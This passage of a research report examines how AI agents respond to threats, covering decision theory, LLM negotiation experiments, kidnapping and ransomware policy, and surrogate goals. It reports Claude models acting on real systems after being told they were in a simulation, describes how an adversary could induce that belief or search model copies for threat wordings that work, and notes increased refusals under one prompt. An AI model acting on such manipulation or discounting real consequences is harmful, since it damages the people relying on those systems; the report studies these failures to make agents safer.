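The Kimi research note shows that training can weaken a model's willingness to reason this way. It reports training Kimi K2.6 on a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the training method scored each answer by its average result against the other 15.

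If a share *c* of those 15 cooperate, an answer that cooperates scores

*c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1

and an answer that defects scores 2*c*. Defecting always scores exactly one point more, so training reinforces it, even though a group that always cooperates gets 1 per game and a group that always defects gets nothing. The method compares single acts while holding the rest of the group fixed, and never compares whole policies.

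After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The note describes the setup as artificially simple and gives no estimate of the effect in commercial training. Casper worried that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce updateful agents. The Kimi result concerns a different trait, but in both cases the method of assigning credit shapes the agent's decision theory without anyone having chosen that theory.

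### Models under threat

Experiments with threats have mostly measured the damage threats do rather than whether the target gives in. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to 12 rounds. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and then decided how much to take. In some runs, the researchers prompted one agent to behave uncooperatively in one of six ways, such as threatening the others to make them give up resources or accept worse terms.

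When all four agents cooperated, groups running on GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every run, and each agent collected 120 units on average. With one uncooperative agent, the resource lasted an average of 6.0 rounds for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, and agents collected an average of 55 and 48 units, respectively. Groups running on the other four models often exhausted the resource even without an uncooperative agent. Groups running on the small Mistral-7B exhausted it in about one round with or without one.

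These averages cover all six behaviors. In the fishing version with GPT-4.1-mini, threats did moderate damage. The fastest collapses came from greed and from moving early to dictate terms, which is the tactic behind commitment races. The figures for fish collected don't show whether the threatener benefited, because they are averages over all four agents. A collapsed fishery resembles a crash in the game of Chicken at least as much as it resembles exploitation.

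In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants negotiate meeting times for their users. An assistant instructed to use threats got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for one without those instructions. But 44.7% of the runs with threats ended with no meeting, a share that longer talks might have reduced.

A sharper test of whether a model honors policies would vary whether the threat depended on a prediction of the model's answer. In one condition, the model would learn that the threatener had predicted its answer before deciding whether to make the threat. In the other, it would learn that the threatener had picked a target at random. A model that honors policies should refuse more often in the first condition, if the prediction is accurate enough, while a model that updates on the threat and reasons causally should refuse equally often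 in both. It would also be useful to know whether models can tell threats from offers, since a policy of refusal should cover only threats. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, studies this question and is listed as forthcoming in 2026.

### Models misled about whether a situation is real

In 2026, Anthropic examined several incidents in which Claude models worked on real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

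An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as in the urn example, so this behavior does not show that the models are updateless. Suppose that treating a simulation as real wastes $100 of testing, while treating reality as a simulation does $100,000 of damage. The best policy is to act as if everything is real unless the chance of a simulation is above 99.9%. An updateful agent reaches the same answer, because nothing in the simulated branch depends on what the agent does in the real one. The models gave too much weight to what they had been told, a mistake either kind of agent could make.

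The incidents also suggest a problem with Casper's proposal to control an AI by encouraging it to think it is in a simulation, because a system that thinks the simulation is a harmless exercise may behave worse. Nobody benefited from the false belief in the way this report's definition of exploitation requires, but an adversary who wanted a model to do something harmful could deliberately encourage the same belief.

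### How much the prompt matters

A model's answers to puzzles are a weaker guide to its conduct when its policy changes from one prompt to another. After its training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating with a copy of itself was irrational. Asked whether LessWrong, a community that favors cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it said so in none of 20. Mentioning the community was enough to bring back the answer it gave before the training.

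Prompts can also change how models handle conflict. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) put eight leading models in a simulated crisis over Greenland's sovereignty. In the English-language runs, prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the binding rules of international law sharply reduced escalation, back to near the baseline. In the repeated games described earlier, adding one sentence about long-term payoffs to the prompt made Qwen much firmer with extortioners.

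Sometimes the prompt supplies part or all of the policy. The models that judged Glass's written strategies applied rules they were given, and a prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) told the model to treat a threat that involved burning money as being as intense as another threat. Such experiments can show that a model follows a policy it is given, but not that it would have chosen one itself.

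The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also cautions that cooperation in simple games is weak evidence of cooperation in real situations, partly because the games leave out much of what real situations involve and partly because the behavior of agents built on language models depends heavily on context.

This dependence matters more when someone is looking for a weakness. Averaging over many prompts shows how a model usually responds to threats, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If a model gives in to 5% of the possible wordings of a threat, an attacker who tries 60 random wordings on a copy has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that succeeds. The attacker can then use that wording on the real model.

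## Policies of refusing threats

The simplest defense against threats is to refuse them all. An attacker who tests threats on a copy of an agent that does this finds none that work. Refusal works as a defense if the attacker can foresee it and would lose by carrying out the threat, because she then does better by leaving the agent alone.

A threatener can foresee a refusal only if it knows something about the agent's goals or policy. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that makes itself intensely averse to giving in to blackmail and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. They argue that an AI would usually make such a change only if it cares how others treat it, if others can at least partly observe its goals, and if it expects the change to advance its original goals.

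The ability to rewrite itself can also make an AI's commitments less credible. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that breaks a promise can later rewrite itself to regain trust, so it has less to lose by breaking it, and others will rely less on its reputation. A blackmailer might likewise expect a self-modifying AI to stop refusing once it faces a real threat. A policy-honoring agent has less reason to do this, because it follows the policy that looked best before the threat arrived, which was to refuse.

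### Where flat refusal fails

Some people who make threats can't predict whether the agent will refuse. If a blackmailer chooses her victims by nationality, for example, a policy of refusing doesn't prevent any threats and only makes them more harmful to the victim.

Some threateners don't mind carrying out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion might cause suffering on a large scale, notes that doing so signals ruthlessness and makes later threats more credible, and that a member of the mafia might gain respect this way. According to the essay, such signals probably hurt the threatener more often than they help, but this is far from certain. The main reason to refuse threats, which the essay also gives, is that giving in encourages others to extort the agent, whereas striking ordinary bargains gives nobody a reason to harm it.

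A threatener may also have bound herself to act before she learned the agent's policy, as in a commitment race. If the agent refuses, she then carries out the threat. A sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder in the road, so a threatener has a reason to make herself look equally unable to move, for example by sending an employee who has no authority to change her terms. The agent should then respond to her rather than to the employee. An obstacle is a threat if someone put it there because they expected people to give way, whereas the agent should swerve to avoid one left by a landslide. To apply this rule, the agent must know how the obstacle got there, which a clever threatener will try to hide.

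### Giving in part of the time

An agent that always refuses often gives up more than deterrence requires. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent could accept a deal it considers unfair, as long as the other side gets less than it would from a fair deal.

His example has two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one program considers 12 each fair, while the other insists on 13 for itself and 11 for its partner. The first program can agree to an outcome worth 10 to itself and 11 to the other. The other program then gains nothing by insisting, since it would have had 12 under the terms it rejected. Both still do better than the 8 they would get by always defecting.

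Yudkowsky later proposed a randomized policy with the same effect. Suppose two players divide $10 in the ultimatum game, and the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer makes an average of $6 × *p*. This is less than $5 if *p* is less than 5/6, so the responder can accept up to 83% of such offers and the proposer will still make less on average than by offering $5.

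| Offer | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Upper limit on the probability of accepting | Responder's average at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6, or 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7, or 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8, or 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9, or 56% | $0.56 |

The responder should stay slightly further below the limit for greedier offers, so that the proposer does worse the more she asks for. A responder who rejected every offer below $5 would get nothing from any of these offers. Honest mistakes also lead to smaller losses under this rule, because a proposer who believes $6 is her fair share loses very little by asking for it.

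The same reasoning applies to threats. Let *G* be what the aggressor gets if the agent gives in, *D* what she gets if it refuses, and *F* what she would get by dealing fairly. Aggression doesn't pay if

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *D* < *F*,

which means that *p* has to be less than (*F* − *D*) ÷ (*G* − *D*).

Consider a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve they get nothing, and in a crash each loses 100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth an average of 2 to each, so 2 is a reasonable fair value. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under

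(2 + 100) ÷ (5 + 100) = 102/105,

or about 97%. The aggressor then averages slightly less than 2. The agent crashes about once in 35 meetings with such drivers and loses an average of 3.8, compared with 100 if it never swerves and 1 if it always does.

The extra loss compared with always swerving is worthwhile if enough other drivers respond to the agent's policy. As a rough illustration, suppose some drivers go straight whatever the agent does, and the rest toss the coin unless going straight would serve them better. Every driver then goes straight against an agent that always swerves, so it loses 1 each time. Never swerving is better only if fewer than 3% of drivers go straight unconditionally, whereas swerving 97% of the time is better as long as fewer than 51% do.

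How often an agent can give in to blackmail without making the threat profitable depends on how much the blackmailer loses when it refuses. In mechanical blackmail, she gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so the agent could pay almost 99.9% of the time and the threat would still be unprofitable. If she threatened it anyway, the agent would lose about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if it always refused. But if a refusal cost her only $1, the agent could pay no more than about 0.1% of the time, which is almost the same as never paying.

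As with random payments to possible liars, the draw must be secret. If a predictor can foresee the result, an agent that pays 99.9% of the time is nearly as exploitable as one that always pays, and always refusing is the better defense.

### What the agent has to know

To calculate the limit, the agent needs to know the other side's payoffs. If it knows nothing about them, it should always refuse, and if it knows a little, it should give in only as often as would be safe under the least favorable assumption. It also has to expect threateners to exaggerate how much a failed threat would hurt them. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's rule, Shlomi warns that any bargaining method that aims for an efficient outcome is vulnerable to lies about what each side wants. A blackmailer who would lose only $1 from a failed threat, but convinces the agent that she would lose $1,000,000, can collect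 almost every time.

The agent also needs a standard of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles*, which generalizes Yudkowsky's idea mathematically, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Players can have different fair sets, and the rule reduces the losses from such disagreements but doesn't eliminate them. When the two AIs disagree about how to divide 100 units, the one that considers 50 each fair can accept the other's demand for 67 just under 50/67 of the time. They then fight in about a quarter of their meetings instead of all of them. But real negotiations can involve dozens of issues, and two honest parties may disagree about them so widely that the rule wastes almost as much as refusing every unfair offer.

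An agent that keeps losing good deals might decide that its standard is wrong. Suppose that after rejecting an offer of $4, the responder lowers its idea of a fair share from $5 to $4.90. It will now accept $4 with a probability of just under 5.1/6, so the same offer is worth almost $5.10 on average to the proposer. She gains from stubbornness after a single concession, and if the responder concedes again after each rejection, it will eventually accept $4 every time.

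The agent could instead revise its standard only in response to evidence that the other side can't manufacture, such as how much work each of them did to produce the $10. It would ignore the other side's repeated requests for more. This prevents the exploitation, but two agents that agree on all the facts but have different ideas of fairness will still lose some deals.

### Telling threats from offers

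An agent that refuses threats has to recognize them. If it treated "pay your mortgage or we will repossess your house" as blackmail and refused to pay, it would lose the house.

Philosophers have found it hard to distinguish threats from offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, most recent work starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In Nozick's account, one person coerces another when the first credibly announces a consequence that makes some act less attractive and the second avoids the act partly for that reason. But an offer has the same logical form as a threat. For example, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

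The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a *baseline*, the situation the listener would otherwise be in. If the outcome the listener likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise, it is an offer. A robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her health, so being hurt for keeping the money is worse than her baseline. A customer who turns down a vacation package is no worse off than before the salesman spoke to her.

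Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer under the first meaning and a threat under the second. Nozick would use whichever baseline the slave prefers, so he counts it as a threat.

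Other philosophers have proposed different baselines. Michael Gorr lets the listener's preferences decide in every case. According to the encyclopedia, this would make an ordinary notice from the power company a coercive threat, because most people would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer asks whether the proposal would leave the listener worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate their rights. Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline is unstable. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred what the handout calls a "subtraction baseline".

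An adversary can exploit an agent's choice of baseline. Suppose an attacker crashes the agent's server every night for a month and then proposes to skip a night for $100. An agent that compares this with what usually happens will see a generous offer. The definition of a threat used since the first section avoids this mistake because its baseline is what would have happened if the speaker had never turned up. Without the attacker, the server would have worked, so the proposal is a threat, while the merchant's higher price is still an offer. A moral baseline would also classify the attacker's proposal as a threat, but the agent would then need a theory of rights, which an adversary could dispute.

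An agent that refuses only threats can still be exploited by extortionate offers, such as the driver's demand for $999,999 from the dying hitchhiker. The rule of giving in part of the time covers these too, because it depends only on whether the other side would get more than its fair share. But people who disagree about the baseline will usually also disagree about what is fair, so the rule doesn't avoid the philosophers' problem.

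Legal penalties are harder to classify. Imprisoning someone harms the prisoner and costs the state money, so announcing a prison sentence for a crime looks like a threat. An agent that broke the law on principle would still do badly, because the state punishes offenders partly to deter everyone else and would not stop for one defiant agent. Many laws also leave people better off than they would be without enforcement. The encyclopedia notes that theories that associate coercion with wrongdoing make it hard to explain how law enforcement can be justified.

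A mortgage lender whose borrower has stopped paying wants the house for its own sake, whether or not repossession frightens other borrowers. This suggests asking whether the speaker would still want to go ahead after the agent had refused, for reasons other than influencing anyone. If so, the announcement is a warning about what the speaker will do anyway, and the agent should take it into account like any other fact.

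An adversary could pass this test by changing what she wants. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to opponents. The AI would then actually want to retaliate if an opponent provoked it. The agent should therefore also ask why the adversary wants revenge. If she acquired that desire so that others would give in to her, her announcement is still a threat.

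### Evidence from kidnapping

For decades, some governments have flatly refused to pay ransoms. The US policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard this on the news and hours later killed two Americans and a Belgian. The United Kingdom also refuses to make concessions, while several other European governments reportedly pay.

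Researchers disagree about whether refusing works. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) studied three groups of countries that make concessions at different rates, using a statistical model that can detect when the rate of kidnapping changed. It found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

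In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jenkins (2018) is more skeptical. He argues that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. He uses a terrorism database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably didn't understand the policy, carried out 18 of the kidnappings. Other kidnappers had good reason to doubt it, because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118 kidnappings, and most of them were apparently criminal gangs, which don't mind whether a government or a family pays. Terrorists may also want publicity or human shields, which they can get without any concession.

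Jenkins also describes what happened when South American guerrillas took hostages around 1970. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the US ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador, then 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to release anyone, but kidnappings continued there. Argentina's government also refused, so the guerrillas demanded ransoms from companies for their executives instead, and the ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. In his view, catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations reduces kidnapping most.

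New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from a think tank in Washington, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 to 2016. It reports no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, but a strong link between the policy and what happened to them. Jihadist groups released 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, compared with 33% of British and 25% of American hostages. Its counts of murdered hostages show a similar difference:

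| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

The number of hostages from each country is weak evidence against deterrence. More Americans than Swiss work in dangerous places, and the figures can't show how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if the US government had paid. Brandt and colleagues' method comes closer to estimating that number. But Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda took many of its recent hostages in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find. He also reports that countries that refuse to pay and countries known for paying differ less than their reputations suggest. In 2001–2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the countries known for paying.

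Both sets of findings could be right, and together they allow a rough estimate of whether refusing saves lives. If concessions increase kidnappings by 87%, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, a country that refuses has about 53 hostages for every 100 it would have if it paid. Kidnappers would kill about ten of the 53 at the murder rate for American hostages, compared with about four of the 100 at the rate for other Western hostages. Refusing would save lives only if it less than doubled each hostage's risk of murder, but the American rate is more than four times the rate for other Westerners.

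This estimate probably makes refusal look worse than it is, because ransom policy explains only part of the difference in murder rates. Jihadists are especially hostile to the United States, and New America also attributes some of the difference to the country's prominence. The estimate also leaves out people killed by terrorists with weapons bought with ransom money. Still, it shows that a policy can deter some kidnappings and yet lead to more hostage deaths than it prevents.

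Countries that refuse to pay ransoms may also suffer because others pay. VOA's *Governments Paying Terror Kidnap Ransoms ‘Put All Citizens at Risk’* describes a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which argued that the lack of a common policy endangers citizens of every country. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they come across, their incentive depends on the average chance that a foreigner's government or family will pay, and one country's refusal hardly changes that average.

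### Evidence from ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to restore it or keep it private. Many governments restrict payments by their own agencies, but CPO Magazine's *UK Preparing Ban on Ransomware Payments for Public Sector and Critical Infrastructure* notes that these rules rarely extend to the wider public sector or to local government. In the United States, North Carolina and Florida are exceptions. A 2021 North Carolina law bars state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. It is unclear whether either law has reduced attacks.

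The United Kingdom announced a broader ban on December 3, 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), it will apply to the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and to operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The government plans to enact it through a National Security Bill. Zorz (2026) reports in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* that the ban will also cover payments to attackers who only threaten to publish stolen data, and that organizations that pay will face penalties, including fines.

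The government's reasoning is the same as the policy-honoring agent's. If criminals know that a hospital can't pay, they have no financial reason to attack it. This depends on criminals knowing whom the ban covers, but the government will tell only the infrastructure operators themselves and, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government did not answer when asked why attackers would hold back if they can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

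Many attackers don't choose their victims carefully. RUSI held a workshop in early 2025 with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Zorz reports that some of them doubted the ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and the United Kingdom probably accounts for less than 10% of the world's victims. Suppose a quarter of all victims pay and the ban covers 2% of victims. If attackers can't tell these victims from the rest, the ban lowers their chance of being paid from 25% to 24.5%, which will deter almost nobody.

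These criminals also lose very little when a victim refuses to pay. By the time they ask for money, they have already broken in and encrypted the data, and leaving it encrypted takes no further effort. Refusal can deter them only if they consider it before they attack. Meanwhile, the victim suffers the harm. *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*, a 2025 article from the legal news service Mondaq, warned that attacks on organizations unable to pay could disrupt essential services for longer. It also noted that although many central government departments were already barred from paying, the assumption that a wider ban would make targets less appealing was untested.

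Attackers may move to private companies, which the ban does not cover, much as Argentina's guerrillas did. Ransomware payments were already falling before the announcement, according to Zorz, so a further fall would not prove that the ban had worked. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect.

### When the threatener can read the policy

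A government's policy of refusal is a promise about what future officials will do under intense pressure, and kidnappers have seen officials break such promises. A blackmailer who can read an agent's code and be sure the agent will run it has much less reason to doubt its policy. She also knows which agent she is threatening beforehand, whereas kidnappers and ransomware gangs often learn who their victims are only afterward. Two of Jenkins's three reasons why refusing might not deter, ignorance and disbelief, therefore largely disappear. A readable policy of refusal could probably deter someone who only wants money more than the kidnapping statistics suggest.

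His third reason still applies. A terrorist who wants publicity or revenge can get it even from an agent that is certain to refuse, so reading the policy beforehand won't deter him. An opportunistic attacker who threatens thousands of systems at once may not bother to read each one's policy, even if all are public. In both cases, readable agents have the same problem as British hospitals.

Being readable also exposes an agent to risks that governments face less. An adversary who reads how the agent recognizes threats can design a threat that the agent will mistake for an offer, like the nightly server crashes. If the agent sometimes gives in, she can look for errors in its estimate of her payoffs. Governments are vague about their policies and make exceptions, which weakens deterrence but also makes loopholes harder to find.

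The kidnapping evidence also suggests doing more than refusing. Catching kidnappers works partly because it makes the crime riskier to attempt, whatever the victim's government does. An agent whose owner could reliably trace and punish threateners would benefit in the same way, and could give in more often without making threats profitable. Some threateners will still misjudge or ignore the agent's policy, whatever it is, and carry out their threats. Refusing can't limit that harm, but a surrogate goal might, by giving threateners something harmless to threaten.

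## Giving the agent a harmless goal to be threatened

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that people will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. In the main example of *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, and she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays. Bob leaves such decisions to an AI agent, which he can make care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

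Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the group's overview *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, a woman who fears death threats comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He hopes that an extortionist will then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her.

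### What the owner gains

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $50 and be worth $50 to Alice, and that the advertisements would do him $1,000 of damage. Suppose also that his agent gives in to 80% of threats and Alice carries out the other 20%.

| Agent's policy | Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in 80% of the time, no surrogate goal | Advertisements | $240 | $20 |
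| Give in 80% of the time, surrogate goal | Burning money | $40 | $20 |
| Always refuse, and Alice foresees it | None | $0 | $0 |
| Always refuse, and Alice threatens anyway | Advertisements | $1,000 | −$100 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob the $200 he would otherwise lose on average when Alice carries out her threats. It doesn't change how often the agent gives in, so he still loses $40 that way. If Alice would have left alone an agent she knew would refuse, she is still exploiting this one. Baumann presents surrogate goals as a solution to only one part of the problem, and owners can combine them with any other defense.

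Once Alice has threatened to burn her own money, giving in looks absurd, because Bob would pay $50 to prevent something that can't hurt him. An updateful agent that cared only about Bob's interests would refuse. Alice would foresee this and threaten the advertisements instead, so Bob would have to change the agent's goals. Baumann points out that an updateless agent needs no such change, because it will treat threats against the surrogate goal as serious if that is the best policy.

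This also avoids a problem that Yudkowsky raised when he considered a similar idea. An agent that really cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann proposes making the agent also want to keep its modified goals, though he is not sure this is satisfactory.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Alice has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, because she is as likely to get her way as before and a failed threat costs her the same $100. A change that leaves nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, defined a stricter version for people who let representatives play a game for them. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play the game G, and let u be the payoffs of the people they represent.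 A modified game G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty.

The players may not know what Π(G) will be. They only need to know that, whatever it is, the modified game will turn out at least as well for each of them.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or yield. If both demand it, their armies fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an army could invade an undefended neighbor.

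The argument that this is safe rests on two assumptions. First, removing options that are worse whatever the other side does, such as going without an army in the original game, doesn't change how the commissions play. Second, the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. Both commissions will then demand the desert in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the old one, but the two leaders now arrive without armies, so nobody fights. Neither country has to estimate the chance of war or agree on a fair division of the desert.

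A policy of refusal, by contrast, deprives Alice of the $20 she would have made on average. Baumann worries that threateners might punish agents for adopting such policies by targeting what the agents originally cared about. He therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any policy that hurts threateners, so that the surrogate goal deflects the punishment too.

These schemes only improve on what the agent would otherwise have done, though. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes Oesterheld's point that the justification for them gives no reason to improve a default policy instead of choosing a quite different one. Bob, for example, would do even better by refusing every threat, if Alice foresees that he will.

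### Conditions for deflecting a threat

Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burning. If she doesn't, she will threaten the advertisements, which leaves Bob no worse off than before. Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Announcing the goal is therefore easier before adopting it. An AI system could have the goal from the start, or a threatener could check for it by running a faithful simulation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can later tell were broken.

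Burning money must also be at least as attractive to Alice as buying advertisements. If each costs her $100, she is indifferent and might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but that changes its behavior toward people who know nothing about the surrogate goal. Or he could make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper by having the agent take a threat to burn $95 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

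Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that this can fail if the threatener has private information. If Alice knows someone who will run the advertisements for $80, she prefers them to burning $95. Bob could get her to switch by having the agent respond to threats to burn $79, but this would also make threatening him more profitable for someone whose advertisements really cost $100, raising her average gain per threat from $20 to $24.20.

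The agent should not pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Bob doesn't want it to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because it is so specific that it would almost never matter in ordinary life. The agent could also care about the sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat, but then the agent has to recognize threats reliably. Either way, an agent that never acts on a goal gives observers little reason to believe it has that goal. Baumann suggests the agent could spend some resources on the goal to be convincing, or its designers could make its goals visible to everyone.

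A threatener who wants to raise the stakes might also threaten both goals at once. To prevent this, Baumann suggests letting the surrogate harm grow without limit, for example by making the agent care about the size of the sphere. The threatener can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### An experiment with language models

The agent must be equally likely to give in to both kinds of threat. If Bob's agent gave in to 80% of threats to advertise but only half of threats to burn money, then on average Alice would gain $20 from threatening to advertise and lose $25 from threatening to burn money. *Implementing surrogate goals* tested whether language models could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

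The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people reviewed and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens to spread damaging rumors if he refuses. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumors would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas.

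Getting a useful starting point took some work. In early trials, some models never gave in to anything, which would have made matching the two responses trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models that giving in is sometimes rational, but that they should ignore threats that do the user no harm. They then compared four methods:

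- **Prompting.** The model received an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to treat the burning of money like an equally expensive attack on the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the model further on examples in which the right response to a surrogate threat was a response to the corresponding ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asked whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, another prompt asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A final prompt, in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals, asked for a decision.
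- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator.** This was the same procedure, but with a model trained to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. Their main measure compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after a method was applied with the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it was applied. They squared the difference and averaged it over scenarios, correcting for the differences that chance alone would produce in small samples. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about three percentage points.

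They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A good method should not change the model's behavior in these scenarios.

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
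| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The version with a fine-tuned translator also beat simple prompting. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and had at most a very small effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt considerably changed responses to ordinary threats. With that prompt, Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on the tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

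The simple prompt requires a model to respond to one situation as it would to another, and learning to predict text doesn't obviously teach this. The model also has the information that the burning won't hurt the user, which is a reason to refuse. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision never receives this information. If the detection and translation are correct, it responds exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. Fine-tuning trains the desired response directly. It worked better when the training examples came from the model itself than from the more powerful GPT-4.

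The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it leaves most inputs unchanged. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text with no mention of surrogate goals. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also affect decisions that don't involve these threats.

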